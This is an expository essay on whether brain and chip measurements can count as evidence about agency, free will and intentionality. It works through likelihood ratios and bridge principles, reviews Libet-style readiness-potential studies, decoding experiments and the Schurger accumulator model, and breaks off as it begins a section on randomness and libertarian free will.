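# Physical measurement as evidence of agency, free will and intentionality in brains and machines

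## What makes a physical measurement evidence about agency?

An electrode can measure the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, a scanner can track changes in the oxygen content of blood in the cortex, and a probe can measure the voltage at a point in a computer chip's circuit. No instrument measures agency, the capacity of a system to act in pursuit of goals rather than merely be moved, but researchers still present physical measurements as evidence that a system acts, that its choices are or are not free, or that its internal states are about something. In the best-known case, the physiologist Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported in 1983 that electrical activity in the brain precedes a person's awareness of intending to move, and some scientists took this as a threat to free will. Because the electrodes recorded only voltages, any conclusion about free will also requires a definition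 of it and a premise that connects free will, so defined, to the voltages.

### Agency, free will, intentionality and intention

Definitions of agency range from very weak to very demanding. In the broadest sense, anything that causes a change in something else is an agent. A narrower definition requires the agent's movement to have an internal cause. In an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, when a caged rat reaches for a food lever, the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat, but if an experimenter pushes the rat's paw, the cause is outside and the rat has not acted. By this standard, a beating heart is also an agent. Artificial intelligence textbooks add that an agent must sense its surroundings and change its behaviour in response, as a thermostat does.

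Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues set a different requirement, which they call minimal agency. Their agent is a unified entity, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accord with a goal, and its most basic goal is to go on existing. Bacteria meet this requirement, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, artificial systems do not, because they do not maintain themselves by metabolism. The standard theory of action, which grew out of Donald Davidson's work, sets one of the most demanding requirements. On that theory, a being acts when its desires, beliefs and intentions cause its movement in the right way and make the movement reasonable from its own point of view.

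Davidson's example of a climber shows why the phrase "in the right way" matters when interpreting a recording. The climber intends to rid himself of the man hanging from his rope, and this intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His intention caused a movement that fits it, yet loosening his grip was not an action. An experiment that detected his intention and proved its causal role would still leave open whether he acted.

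Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who model agency on human intentional action have trouble giving a positive account of simpler forms. The neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is not an all-or-none phenomenon. If so, there can still be evidence that one system is more of an agent than another. A harder problem is that agency has what Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, calls teleological and normative implications. An agent has a goal and can do well or badly at achieving it. A membrane potential of −60 millivolts counts as a success or failure only relative to a goal that someone has to supply.

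Free will is more than agency. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers usually define it as the kind and degree of control over their actions and decisions that people need to deserve praise or blame for them. Philosophers disagree about what this control requires, and much of the disagreement is about determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go afterward.

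Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true. On one influential compatibilist account, an action is free if it comes from a mechanism in the agent that can recognise reasons and change behaviour in response. Incompatibilists deny that free will can exist in a deterministic world. They typically accept that a free agent must respond to reasons, but many add that more than one option must be open to her with all the physical facts held fixed, including her mood, her brain and the whole history of the universe up to that moment. Waller (2019), in *Free Will*, calls this "deep openness", following the philosopher Alfred Mele. Incompatibilists who think some people have free will are called libertarians, in a non-political sense, and those who think nobody has it are called free will sceptics.

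Intentionality is the property of a state of being about something, and *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives "aboutness" as its nearest synonym. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. The object of such a state need not exist. Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if he existed, but a reader can admire Sherlock Holmes, who doesn't. This makes intentionality unusual to measure, because an electrode can record activity in the reader's brain, but there is no Holmes to measure. Intention is different from intentionality. To intend something is to be settled on doing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* lists intentions as one of many kinds of state with intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and hatreds.

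Ordinary cases show that agency, intention, free will and intentionality are distinct. Waller describes a woman named Jan who knocks an elderly pedestrian to the ground. If Jan had a seizure, her body moved but she did not act. If she ran into the crowd because she was late for a play, she acted, and the bystanders may well blame her. A person with a severe compulsion to steal has agency and an intention when she takes a necklace, but may lack free will. A belief that it will rain has intentionality, but the person who holds it need not intend anything. A bacterium that swims towards food is an agent by Barandiaran's definition, although it has no state that is about the food.

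### What instruments can record

The quantities in dispute are few in kind, and most are familiar to any physiologist or electrical engineer.

| System | Quantity | What the instrument registers | Typical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Ion-channel current | Charge flowing through protein pores in a cell membrane | Picoamperes for one channel |
| Brain | Membrane potential | Voltage between the inside and outside of a cell | Tens of millivolts |
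| Brain | Spike | A brief swing of the membrane potential that travels along a nerve fibre | About a millisecond |
| Brain | Scalp voltage | The summed electrical fields of very many neurons, through the skull | Microvolts |
| Brain | Blood-oxygen signal | Changes in blood oxygenation that follow neural activity | Delayed by seconds, averaged over millimetres |
| Chip | Node voltage | Electrical potential at one point in a circuit | Around a volt |
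| Chip | Stored bit | Which of two physical states a memory cell is in | 0 or 1 |
| Chip | Network activation | A number that a program computes for one unit of an artificial neural network | Depends on the number format |

Researchers compute other quantities from these measurements. The readiness potential, a slow negative drift in scalp voltage before a self-initiated movement, usually emerges only when they average recordings over many movements. A decoder is a statistical model fitted to recorded activity to predict a choice or the content of a thought. The readiness potential and a decoder's output may look closer to psychology than a current in picoamperes does, but whatever their names suggest, they are still functions of currents, voltages and bits.

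### From a reading to a degree of belief

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and it measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

*posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | hypothesis true) / P(observation | hypothesis false)*

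Suppose an engineer examines an unfamiliar device and puts the odds that it pursues a goal at 1 to 1. She then finds a pattern in the node voltages that 80 per cent of goal-pursuing devices would show, compared with 40 per cent of other devices. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability that the device pursues a goal rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she had started with a probability of 1 in 100, the same pattern would have raised it to about 2 in 100. If 80 per cent of both kinds of device would show the pattern, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and her odds would not change.

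A reading that is equally probable for both sorts of device does not help the engineer tell them apart, however precise it is, though precision is easily mistaken for strong evidence. For example, an oscilloscope with a thousand times the resolution would not help if both sorts of device produce the same trace.

### Bridge principles

Nobody can look up the 0.8 and the 0.4. To estimate them, the engineer would need to know how often the pattern occurs in devices that pursue goals, and for that she needs a statement connecting goal pursuit with voltages, which philosophers call a bridge principle. Ernest Nagel introduced bridge principles into the theory of scientific reduction, where they link the terms of one theory to those of another so that one can derive, for example, the laws of heat from the laws of molecular motion. The same idea applies to any concept, such as agency, that someone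 hopes to infer from a measured quantity.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel thought that the link might be a matter of meaning, convention or empirical fact. If "agent" means a thing whose movements start inside it, then locating the cause of a thing's movement settles whether it is an agent by the meaning of the word. Chip designers rely on convention when they count voltages above some threshold as a 1, and they can publish that convention for everyone to follow. No one has published such a convention for neurons. A factual link has to be discovered, and claims about it can turn out to be wrong. A researcher who stipulates that "agent" means any system with feedback, and then finds feedback in a device, has shown only that the device has feedback.

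A measurement can be evidence about agency with a weaker link between the physical and the mental than Nagel's reductions required. He usually stated bridge principles as two-way links (a system has one property if and only if it has the other), whereas a likelihood ratio requires only a link that makes the reading more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. But it does require that link, and people who disagree about what agency is will not agree about it.

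In another invented case, a woman chooses many times between two charities while an instrument records her brain activity. Activity in one circuit follows the reasons before her, such as how many people each charity would help, and whenever the activity takes the same form she makes the same choice. A compatibilist who identifies free choice with responsiveness to reasons will think this recording more likely if she chooses freely than if she chooses compulsively. If he puts the probabilities at 0.8 and 0.4, he goes from even odds to a probability of 2/3 that she chooses freely. An incompatibilist who thinks free choice requires open options may give more weight to the regularity, which is what one would expect if the prior state of the brain fixed the choice. The incompatibilist might put the probabilities at 0.4 if the woman is free and 0.8 if she is not, and would then go from even odds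 to 1/3, although neither observer has misread the recording.

The incompatibilist should probably bring the two likelihoods she assigns to the recording closer together, because deep openness concerns the total state of the world, which no laboratory ever repeats, and because a person with open options may still give to the more effective charity every time. A sceptic who is certain that free will is impossible, whether or not determinism is true, cannot use the recording at all, because she gives free will a prior probability of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise.

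Experimental philosophers have studied how people apply the word "free", which might help decide between the two bridge principles, but the results reviewed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science conflict. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe asked participants about a deterministic universe. When the question was abstract, 86 per cent gave the incompatibilist answer that nobody there could be fully responsible. But when it concerned a particular man who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 per cent held him responsible.

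Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found that people's judgments also depend on how the causes are described. A strong majority judged agents free and responsible when the agents' own mental states completely caused their decisions, but fewer than 20 per cent did when neural events completely caused them. Nahmias argues that people take the neural description to mean that the agent's thoughts make no difference, which determinism does not imply. Participants may also never have accepted the scenario. In work by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, only 47 per cent judged that an agent in a concrete deterministic case could not have acted otherwise. Answers like these seem a weak basis for a bridge principle, and even agreement would not have settled the question, since people also agree on many false claims about physics.

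In practice an investigator will be unsure of her bridge principle, and she can calculate how much this doubt weakens the evidence. If the engineer gives her principle a 50 per cent chance of being right, she has to average two cases. If the principle is right, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 as before. If it is wrong, the pattern is unrelated to goals and occurs in 60 per cent of devices of either sort. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, which give a ratio of 1.4 and a final probability of 7/12, or about 0.58, instead of 0.67. Measuring the same device again would reduce the error in the voltages but not her doubt about the principle.

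### Temperature and levels of description

One might think that the whole enterprise fails for a simpler reason, namely that no ion channel and no transistor has a goal. The same reasoning would show that nobody can measure temperature. In an ideal gas, temperature is fixed by an average over the molecules:

*mean kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2) k T*

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm day, the mean comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A single molecule has a kinetic energy, which may be far above or below the mean, and it has no temperature. The thermometer works all the same. Temperature belongs to a higher level of description, that is, a coarser grain at which one describes the same system, and choices stand to neurons in something like this way.

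Temperature also shows how one property can have several physical bases, which philosophers call multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains that the formula for temperature in a gas does not apply to a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate within a lattice. Temperature has a different basis again in a plasma, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that pain is also multiply realised, since mammals, birds and octopuses all seem able to feel pain with very different nervous systems. Polger (2024), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. Whether a given kind has many realisers is an empirical question, and Polger concludes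 that memory probably has many but water does not.

If agency resembles memory in this respect, bridge principles apply only to a limited range of systems. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim both argued that identities between mental and physical states hold within a type of system, so the physical basis of pain may differ between humans and molluscs. A principle that researchers establish in human brains would then support conclusions only about human brains. A chip might lack the human sign of agency and still be an agent with a different physical basis, or show a similar signal without being an agent. Terence Horgan went further, suggesting that the basis of a thought could vary within a single person. However, Kim and John Bickle point out that neuroscientists routinely assume that mechanisms are continuous across species and draw conclusions from that assumption. Neuroscience can therefore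 help determine how widely the principles apply, though its results with rats and monkeys provide little evidence about silicon chips.

The level of description also affects what one can predict. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described an American pedestrian who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials a 9 and then a 1. Anyone who knows what the man saw and wants can predict that he will dial another 1. Pylyshyn argued that a description of the man's neurons and muscle contractions would miss the generalisation behind that prediction, because people can learn the emergency number, notice an accident and move their fingers in indefinitely many physical ways. The pattern in these physical events is real, but it appears only when someone groups the events by what they mean to the caller.

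Higher-level properties can still be explained physically. Physicists measure temperature at the higher level, for example, and explain it in terms of molecules. *Biological agency* rejects the claim, made by some biologists and philosophers, that physiological mechanisms and natural selection cannot explain the agency of organisms. It argues that this claim is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

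The comparison with temperature has a weak point, because no instrument measures agency. Physicists had thermometers, and laws relating temperature to pressure and volume, long before they identified temperature with molecular motion, so they could check the proposed bridge principle against readings they already trusted. A bridge principle for agency has to start from cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a rat reaching for a lever (agency) and a woman having a seizure (not agency). Extending it to a bacterium or a chip is an extrapolation.

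## Do brain signals that precede a conscious decision count against free will?

An experimenter can record a person's brain activity and also ask her when she decided to act. Libet did both in 1983, and most later research on brain activity and free will either extends his experiment or tries to explain its results differently.

### Libet's experiment and the argument built on it

Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential in 1965. Libet wanted to know whether it starts before or after the conscious intention to move. A participant sat with electrodes on her scalp and watched a spot circle a clock face. She let the spot go round once, then moved her hand whenever she felt like it, without choosing the moment in advance. Afterwards she reported where the spot had been when she first felt the urge to move. Libet aligned the voltage traces from many movements at the instant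 of movement and averaged them.

On average, people placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, and by then the readiness potential had already begun. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* gives the gap as more than 350 milliseconds, while Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, give it as some 300. Libet concluded that the brain may start voluntary actions unconsciously. The argument from his data to a denial of free will has several steps, most of which people leave unstated:

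1. The readiness potential begins about 350 milliseconds before the time at which people report first intending to move.
2. Those reports are accurate to within much less than 350 milliseconds.
3. The readiness potential begins when the brain decides to move.
4. So the brain decides to move before the person consciously intends to.
5. A person acts freely only if her conscious intention starts the action.
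6. The choices for which people deserve praise or blame come about in the same way as these hand movements.
7. So people do not make those choices freely.

Libet measured only what the first premise describes. Premises 3 and 5 are bridge principles, the third connecting a voltage with deciding and the fifth connecting the order of events with freedom. Libet did not draw the final conclusion, because he thought people could still consciously cancel a movement the brain had begun.

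### Predicting a choice from earlier activity

If the brain decides first, a researcher should be able to read the decision from a recording before the person is aware of it. In 2008 Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues tried this with a brain scanner. As *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* describes the main study, participants had two buttons, one for each hand, and decided at some point which to press. Letters appeared on a screen in random order, and participants reported which letter they were looking at when they decided. A classifier, which sorts recordings into categories, used the blood-oxygen signal in the frontopolar cortex and the precuneus to tell left from right up to a few seconds before the reported decision. It did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing but was still often wrong.

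In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from single neurons in people, which is rarely possible. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in twelve patients with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures, and the patients performed Libet's task. The electrodes picked up 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a few neurons that the software could not separate. In the medial frontal lobe, 128 of 760 units (17 per cent) changed their firing rate in the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge, compared with 8 per cent in the temporal lobe. One cell's firing rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes a second, starting about 700 milliseconds before the urge.

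Fried and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell whether a short stretch of activity came from the run-up to the urge or from a baseline period more than two seconds before the urge. Chance was again 50 per cent. With 256 units from the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements, accuracy was above 80 per cent at 700 milliseconds before the urge. With 512 units from across the frontal lobe, it was nearly 90 per cent at 500 milliseconds and over 70 per cent at one second. No patient had that many electrodes, so the researchers pooled units from different patients and treated their activity as simultaneous. In one session with 37 units recorded simultaneously, accuracy at 500 milliseconds was 73 per cent.

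These percentages are impressive, but they come from an easier task than predicting whether someone is about to move. Every stretch of activity came from a trial that ended in a movement, and the researchers knew when the movement had happened. Suppose a classifier had to process a whole trial without this information. The urge came on average about six seconds into the trial, so there are roughly fifteen stretches of 400 milliseconds to classify. If the classifier flags the one correct stretch 80 per cent of the time and each of the other fourteen 20 per cent, it will average 0.8 correct flags and 2.8 false ones per trial, so only 22 per cent of its flags will be right.

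Fried and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a classifier moved through each trial and had to detect when the urge arrived. It missed only 2 per cent of urges, and its estimates fell on average 152 milliseconds before the reported time, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. This is closer to detecting an urge than to forecasting one. In three patients who could also choose which hand to use, the classifier identified the hand well above chance, but from a small sample of 83 units.

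Clara Starkweather, Edward Chang and colleagues studied a more engaging decision than pressing a key for no reason, in work published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. According to Kalinga TV's *Brain activity can predict risky decisions before they happen*, six patients with implanted electrodes played a video game in which they chose whether to go down hallways lined with bombs to reach treasure chests. Activity in one part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, rose before a patient took a risk, and activity in another part about two centimetres away rose before a patient avoided one. The researchers could use these signals to predict a patient's choice nearly half a second ahead. When risk and reward were closely balanced, the two signals switched back and forth until one prevailed.

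Kalinga TV gives no accuracy or chance level, so it is hard to judge how strong this prediction is. Some of the choices would be easy to predict without electrodes, since almost anyone will enter a hallway with treasure and no bombs. The signals also may not have come before conscious thought. A patient looking at a row of bombs is presumably already thinking about whether to go in, and the switching signals may be part of that thinking.

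Above-chance prediction shows that the earlier brain activity carries information about the later choice. It doesn't show that the activity caused the choice or that the person had already decided. Showing causation would take an intervention, such as the electrical stimulation that can give a patient an urge to move. A friend who knows a woman's tastes may predict her order in a café nine times out of ten before she has decided, and few people would think her less free for that. Most people who believe in free will also believe that decisions depend on what the brain was doing a moment earlier, so they would expect some prediction to be possible. For most versions of the dispute, better-than-chance prediction is therefore about equally likely whether or not people have free will, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

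### How noise can produce a readiness potential

For more than forty years, almost no one questioned the premise that the readiness potential begins when the brain decides. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposed an alternative. Libet's participants had to move at some point but had no reason to prefer one moment to another. Schurger and colleagues suggested that in this situation the brain brings motor activity close to the threshold for movement, and random fluctuations then carry it across.

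Their model is a leaky stochastic accumulator. Psychologists already used such models for perceptual decisions, where evidence adds up until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. In the Libet task there is no evidence to add up, and the accumulator receives little except noise:

*Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt*

Here *x* is the level of activity and *Δx* is its change over a short time step *Δt*. *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which reflects the participant's knowledge that she should not wait forever. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* back towards zero in proportion to the size of *x*. *ξ* is a random number drawn at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *c* sets the size of the noise. When *x* reaches a threshold, *β*, the model produces a movement. Schurger and colleagues used *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.298, with time in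 seconds.

Without noise, *x* would settle at *I/k* = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, and the model would never produce a movement. With noise, *x* varies around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c/√(2k)* = 0.1. The threshold is only about 0.8 standard deviations above this average, so *x* is likely to cross it before long. The leak is slow, however, so deviations from the average fade gradually. If *x* is above 0.22 now, on average about 61 per cent of the excess will remain after one second and 37 per cent after two.

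Now suppose that someone collects all the moments at which *x* stands at the threshold and averages what came before them. This kind of noise looks the same whether one runs it forwards or backwards, so the average level *t* seconds earlier is

*0.22 + 0.078 × e^(−0.5t)*

This comes to 0.237 three seconds before, 0.249 two seconds before, 0.267 one second before and 0.298 at the threshold. The average curve rises increasingly steeply, and when flipped upside down, because the scalp voltage is negative, it looks much like a readiness potential. (Keeping only the first crossing in each trial, as Schurger and colleagues did, makes the last part of the rise steeper still.) Yet nothing special happened three seconds before the crossing in any single run. The ramp comes from selecting the stretches of noise that ended at the threshold and leaving out all the similar rises that fell back. Similarly,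 if a share price fluctuates at random, its average path over the week before it first reaches £10 will climb, even though nobody decided in advance that it would get there.

Schurger and colleagues chose the model's three free parameters (push, leak and threshold) to match how long participants waited before moving. With no further adjustment, the model's average ramp matched the measured readiness potential of fourteen people from 3 seconds to 150 milliseconds before the button press, with an r² of 0.96. Schurger and colleagues use "decision" to mean only the crossing of the threshold, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the press. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before the press. If they are right about the crossing, there is no 350-millisecond gap between decision and awareness.

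They also tested a prediction that the traditional view does not make. If motor activity constantly drifts towards and away from the threshold, people should respond faster to an unexpected cue when their activity happens to be high. Thirteen participants did Libet's task, but sometimes a click interrupted them and they had to press the button as quickly as possible. The scalp voltage was more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third, and the difference was already there in the half-second before the click. Participants could not foresee the click, so they could not have been preparing for it. If readiness simply grew with waiting, the fast responses would have clustered late in the trials, but they did not.

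Schurger and colleagues said their study shows only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous activity. Other models can produce the same shape. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) discusses one in which activity rises in a straight line, at a slope that varies randomly from trial to trial, until it triggers the movement. There is also some evidence of real preparation. *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018) found that brain activity becomes more uniform across trials before a self-initiated action than before an instructed one. The accumulator can reproduce this only if its input noise is assumed to shrink before the movement. Real neural noise is also correlated over long periods, unlike the noise in the original equation, so *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential,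 Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) revised the model to include this correlation.

An early decision is still possible, but the accumulator model removes most of the support that the readiness potential gave to that idea, because the average would show a ramp whether or not the brain had decided early. The same explanation may apply to brain imaging. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* reports that activity in sensory, association and motor cortex increases several seconds before self-initiated movements, and attributes the increases to accumulation. Schurger and colleagues suggest that the early bias in Soon's study may also have been a fluctuation. Such a fluctuation would still help a classifier, because a person whose activity is already high is more likely to cross the threshold soon.

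### Cancelling a movement

Even if the readiness potential marks the start of an action in the brain, the person may still be able to stop that action. Libet himself defended free will this way. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* illustrates the defence with a person who resists an urge to hit someone, but objects that doing the right thing sometimes requires action rather than restraint.

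In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can cancel a movement at this stage. A computer monitored each participant's brain activity in real time and gave a stop signal when it detected a readiness potential. As *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports, participants could cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. If the signal came later, they could not help moving. This point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and researchers may never be able to locate it in a single trial.

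A readiness potential is therefore not sufficient for a movement. This counts against the idea that its onset marks an irrevocable decision, though it could still mark a decision, since people can revoke those. The finding gives less support to Libet's conscious veto. Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, let participants choose between pressing a key quickly and holding back for a moment, and found that brain activity before the signal to choose predicted their choice. *Predict or classify* likewise attributes the veto to specific brain networks. If earlier brain activity makes a decision unfree, it also makes a decision to cancel unfree.

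### When does an intention become conscious?

Libet's argument also depends on people knowing when they first intended to move. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) traces his clock back to Wilhelm Wundt, who used it to study the perception of sounds and other stimuli and never assumed that the reported times were accurate. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, for example, and early experimenters found that faster pointers led to later reports. Researchers can correct for such errors when the stimulus is a sound, because they know when it occurred, but they have nothing to compare with the reported time of an intention. Libet did test his participants on the timing of a touch, and their average error was only about 50 milliseconds, but they may have been less accurate about urges.

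The movement may also distort the report. Huang and colleagues point out that when an action follows an intention, people may remember the intention as closer to the action than it really was. Correcting for this would move the intention earlier and shrink Libet's gap. Fried and colleagues estimated how large such errors could be by shifting the reported times and counting how many neurons still appeared to respond. Shifts of about 200 milliseconds in either direction made little difference, while shifts of several hundred milliseconds did not fit the data. This estimate depends on the assumption that the neurons track the urge.

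Some researchers have stopped using the clock and instead interrupt people at random moments to ask what they are intending. In two earlier experiments of this kind, readiness potentials appeared when people said they had been preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that in some of those trials people had been too close to moving to stop, so they designed a task to separate out such trials. Their 24 participants pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If they heard a tone, they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to move. A press within 200 milliseconds of the tone counted as a failure to stop.

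Among the 20 participants whose recordings showed a readiness potential before ordinary movements, the voltage before the tone was related to failures to stop but not to reports of preparation. When Gavenas and colleagues combined the two kinds of trial, a ramp reappeared before "yes" answers, which suggests how the earlier result could have arisen. They concluded that the early readiness potential does not mark the beginning of a conscious intention. Their modelling suggested that people who say "yes" may instead be sensing the level of the accumulator at the moment they are asked.

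Huang and colleagues got a different result with a more natural task. Participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category, such as animals. Sometimes a tone interrupted them between words, and they reported whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which one. Across two experiments with 51 participants, conscious intention appeared more than a second before the estimated start of typing. Activity resembling a readiness potential was stronger before the tone when people said they had been about to type. It had also shifted towards the side of the brain that controls the hand they would have used for the first letter.

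An intention that is conscious a second before the action would precede the readiness potential in Libet's data, which begins a little over half a second before it. But the two numbers come from different tasks: someone who has just thought of the word "zebra" knows what she is going to type well before her fingers move, whereas Libet's participants had nothing to think of. Huang and colleagues also had to estimate when typing would have begun, because the tone had interrupted it. Unlike Gavenas and colleagues, they did not tell people to stop at the tone, although they excluded answers in which people seemed to have gone on typing.

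The conflict between the two studies may partly be about what "conscious" means. Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett proposed that an intention passes two thresholds. After the first, a person will recognise the intention if someone asks, and after the second she notices it without a prompt. Libet's clock presumably measures when an intention passes the second threshold, while random interruptions can detect it after the first. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* compared the onset times reported in different studies for brain activity and awareness, and found them so variable that they probably mark different stages of deciding. In that case "before the conscious decision" has no single meaning, and anyone making Libet's argument needs to say which stage of awareness matters for freedom and why.

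### Choices that matter and choices without alternatives

Nobody deserves much praise or blame for when they flex a finger, but the argument against free will works only if such movements resemble choices that people care about. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do. Participants chose between charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would receive money, and in others it was arbitrary because it made no difference. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, the readiness potential appeared for the arbitrary choices but not for the deliberate ones.

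Maoz and colleagues showed that the signal behind most of the controversy may be absent in the choices that matter most for responsibility. This is a serious problem for generalising from Libet. The result fits the accumulator model quite well, since noise should matter most when a person has no reason to prefer one option. Deliberate choices can still have other precursors in the brain. The orbitofrontal signals in the bomb game came before choices with something at stake, and other signals may precede a donation.

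In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 49 adults while they made free choices between two options and forced choices with only one. Participants always responded with the right hand, so that deciding would not be confused with choosing a hand. The researchers examined three signals: the centro-parietal positivity, which builds up as evidence accumulates in perceptual tasks; the strength of rhythms between 8 and 30 hertz, which changes as people prepare to move; and the readiness potential over the left hemisphere. *Are Your Choices Really Yours?*, by two of the researchers (Fong and Feuerriegel, 2026), explains that the options were coloured balloons and reports that activity climbed to the same peak before free and forced choices, and climbed faster when people decided faster.

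A signal that looks the same before free and forced choices has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it cannot support the conclusion that free choices are no freer than forced ones. "Free" here means only that there were two balloons on the screen, and a person could pick one of them without having free will in any sense that philosophers argue about.

### Which theories could such data contradict?

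The most vulnerable theory is the one in Libet's argument, that a free action has to begin with a conscious intention. Dualists who think the conscious mind sets the brain in motion from outside are committed to something like this. It would be strong evidence against their theory if researchers could show that the brain had settled on moving before any relevant conscious intention appeared, and that ordinary choices work the same way. The evidence for both claims is currently weak. The neural decision may come as late as the reported urge, and the readiness potential may be absent before deliberate choices.

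The psychologist Daniel Wegner drew a broader conclusion from Libet's experiments. According to *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), he thought that the experience of causing one's own actions is an illusion that people construct after the fact. This would worry many compatibilists as well, since most of them think that what people consciously want and believe affects what they do. But an urge that arrives late in one task does not show that conscious thoughts never make a difference. Libet's participants were moving their hands in his laboratory only because they had already consciously agreed to.

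For compatibilists who identify free will with responsiveness to reasons, early brain activity is not in itself much evidence against free will. They expect a person's reasons to work through her brain, and a mechanism that takes half a second to respond to reasons still responds to them. An experimenter could test for responsiveness by offering a man £100 to press the right button after a classifier has predicted from a brain scan that he will press the left. If he understood the offer and wanted the money, but still pressed the left button whenever the classifier had predicted it, he would not be responding to reasons, and this could count against his having free will on the compatibilists' view. None of the experiments above found anything close to this.

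Whether these signals count against libertarian free will depends on which choices a libertarian regards as free. László Bernáth, in a chapter of the collection edited by Feltz and colleagues, argues that experiments like Libet's can be evidence against libertarian theories that treat all decisions alike, but not against theories that restrict free will to a special class of decisions the existing experiments don't cover. He suggests ways of modifying the experiments to test some of these decisions. Someone who thinks that people exercise free will only in difficult moral choices can accept everything Libet found about hand movements, but her theory is harder to test, which is a disadvantage.

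*Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* defends a libertarian view about torn decisions, in which a person has two or more options that seem equally good and picks one without resolving the tie. The readiness potential might cause such a decision to occur at a certain moment without affecting which option the person picks. This reply seems not to work for Soon's experiment, where earlier brain activity predicted which of two buttons the person would press. But the libertarian view requires only that the earlier state leave more than one option open, which it can do while making one of them more likely. If a classifier were right in 60 cases out of 100, a libertarian could say that the person was inclined toward one option but could have picked either.

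Perfect prediction of torn decisions, seconds in advance and in people the classifier was not trained on, would be much harder for her to explain, because it would be strong evidence that the options were not open at the time of choosing. Imperfect prediction does not show that the options were open, because a scanner or a few hundred electrodes miss most of the brain's activity, and the missing activity might settle the choice. The noise in the accumulator model does not by itself help her either. It may stand for processes that are fully determined but too complicated to model, and even real chance in the brain might not give people any more control over what they do.

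## Can randomness in molecules, neurons or chips count for or against free will?

Incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free will, have a reason to care whether anything in the brain happens by chance. The best-known argument for their view is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) illustrates it with the age of the dinosaurs. If determinism is true, the state of the universe 100 million years ago and the laws of nature together fix what a woman will choose today. She cannot change that past state, so she cannot change her choice and has no free will. Someone who accepts this argument and still believes in free will has to think that some events are undetermined, and the moment of choice is the natural place to look for them.

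The philosopher Mark Balaguer focuses on torn decisions, such as a woman's choice between two job offers that she finds equally good. His boldest hypothesis is that the complete state of the world just before she decides gives each job a probability of about one half, and nothing further causes her to take one rather than the other. He argues that the choice is then hers, because she makes it consciously and on purpose and nothing outside her makes it for her. He regards the hypothesis as an open scientific question.

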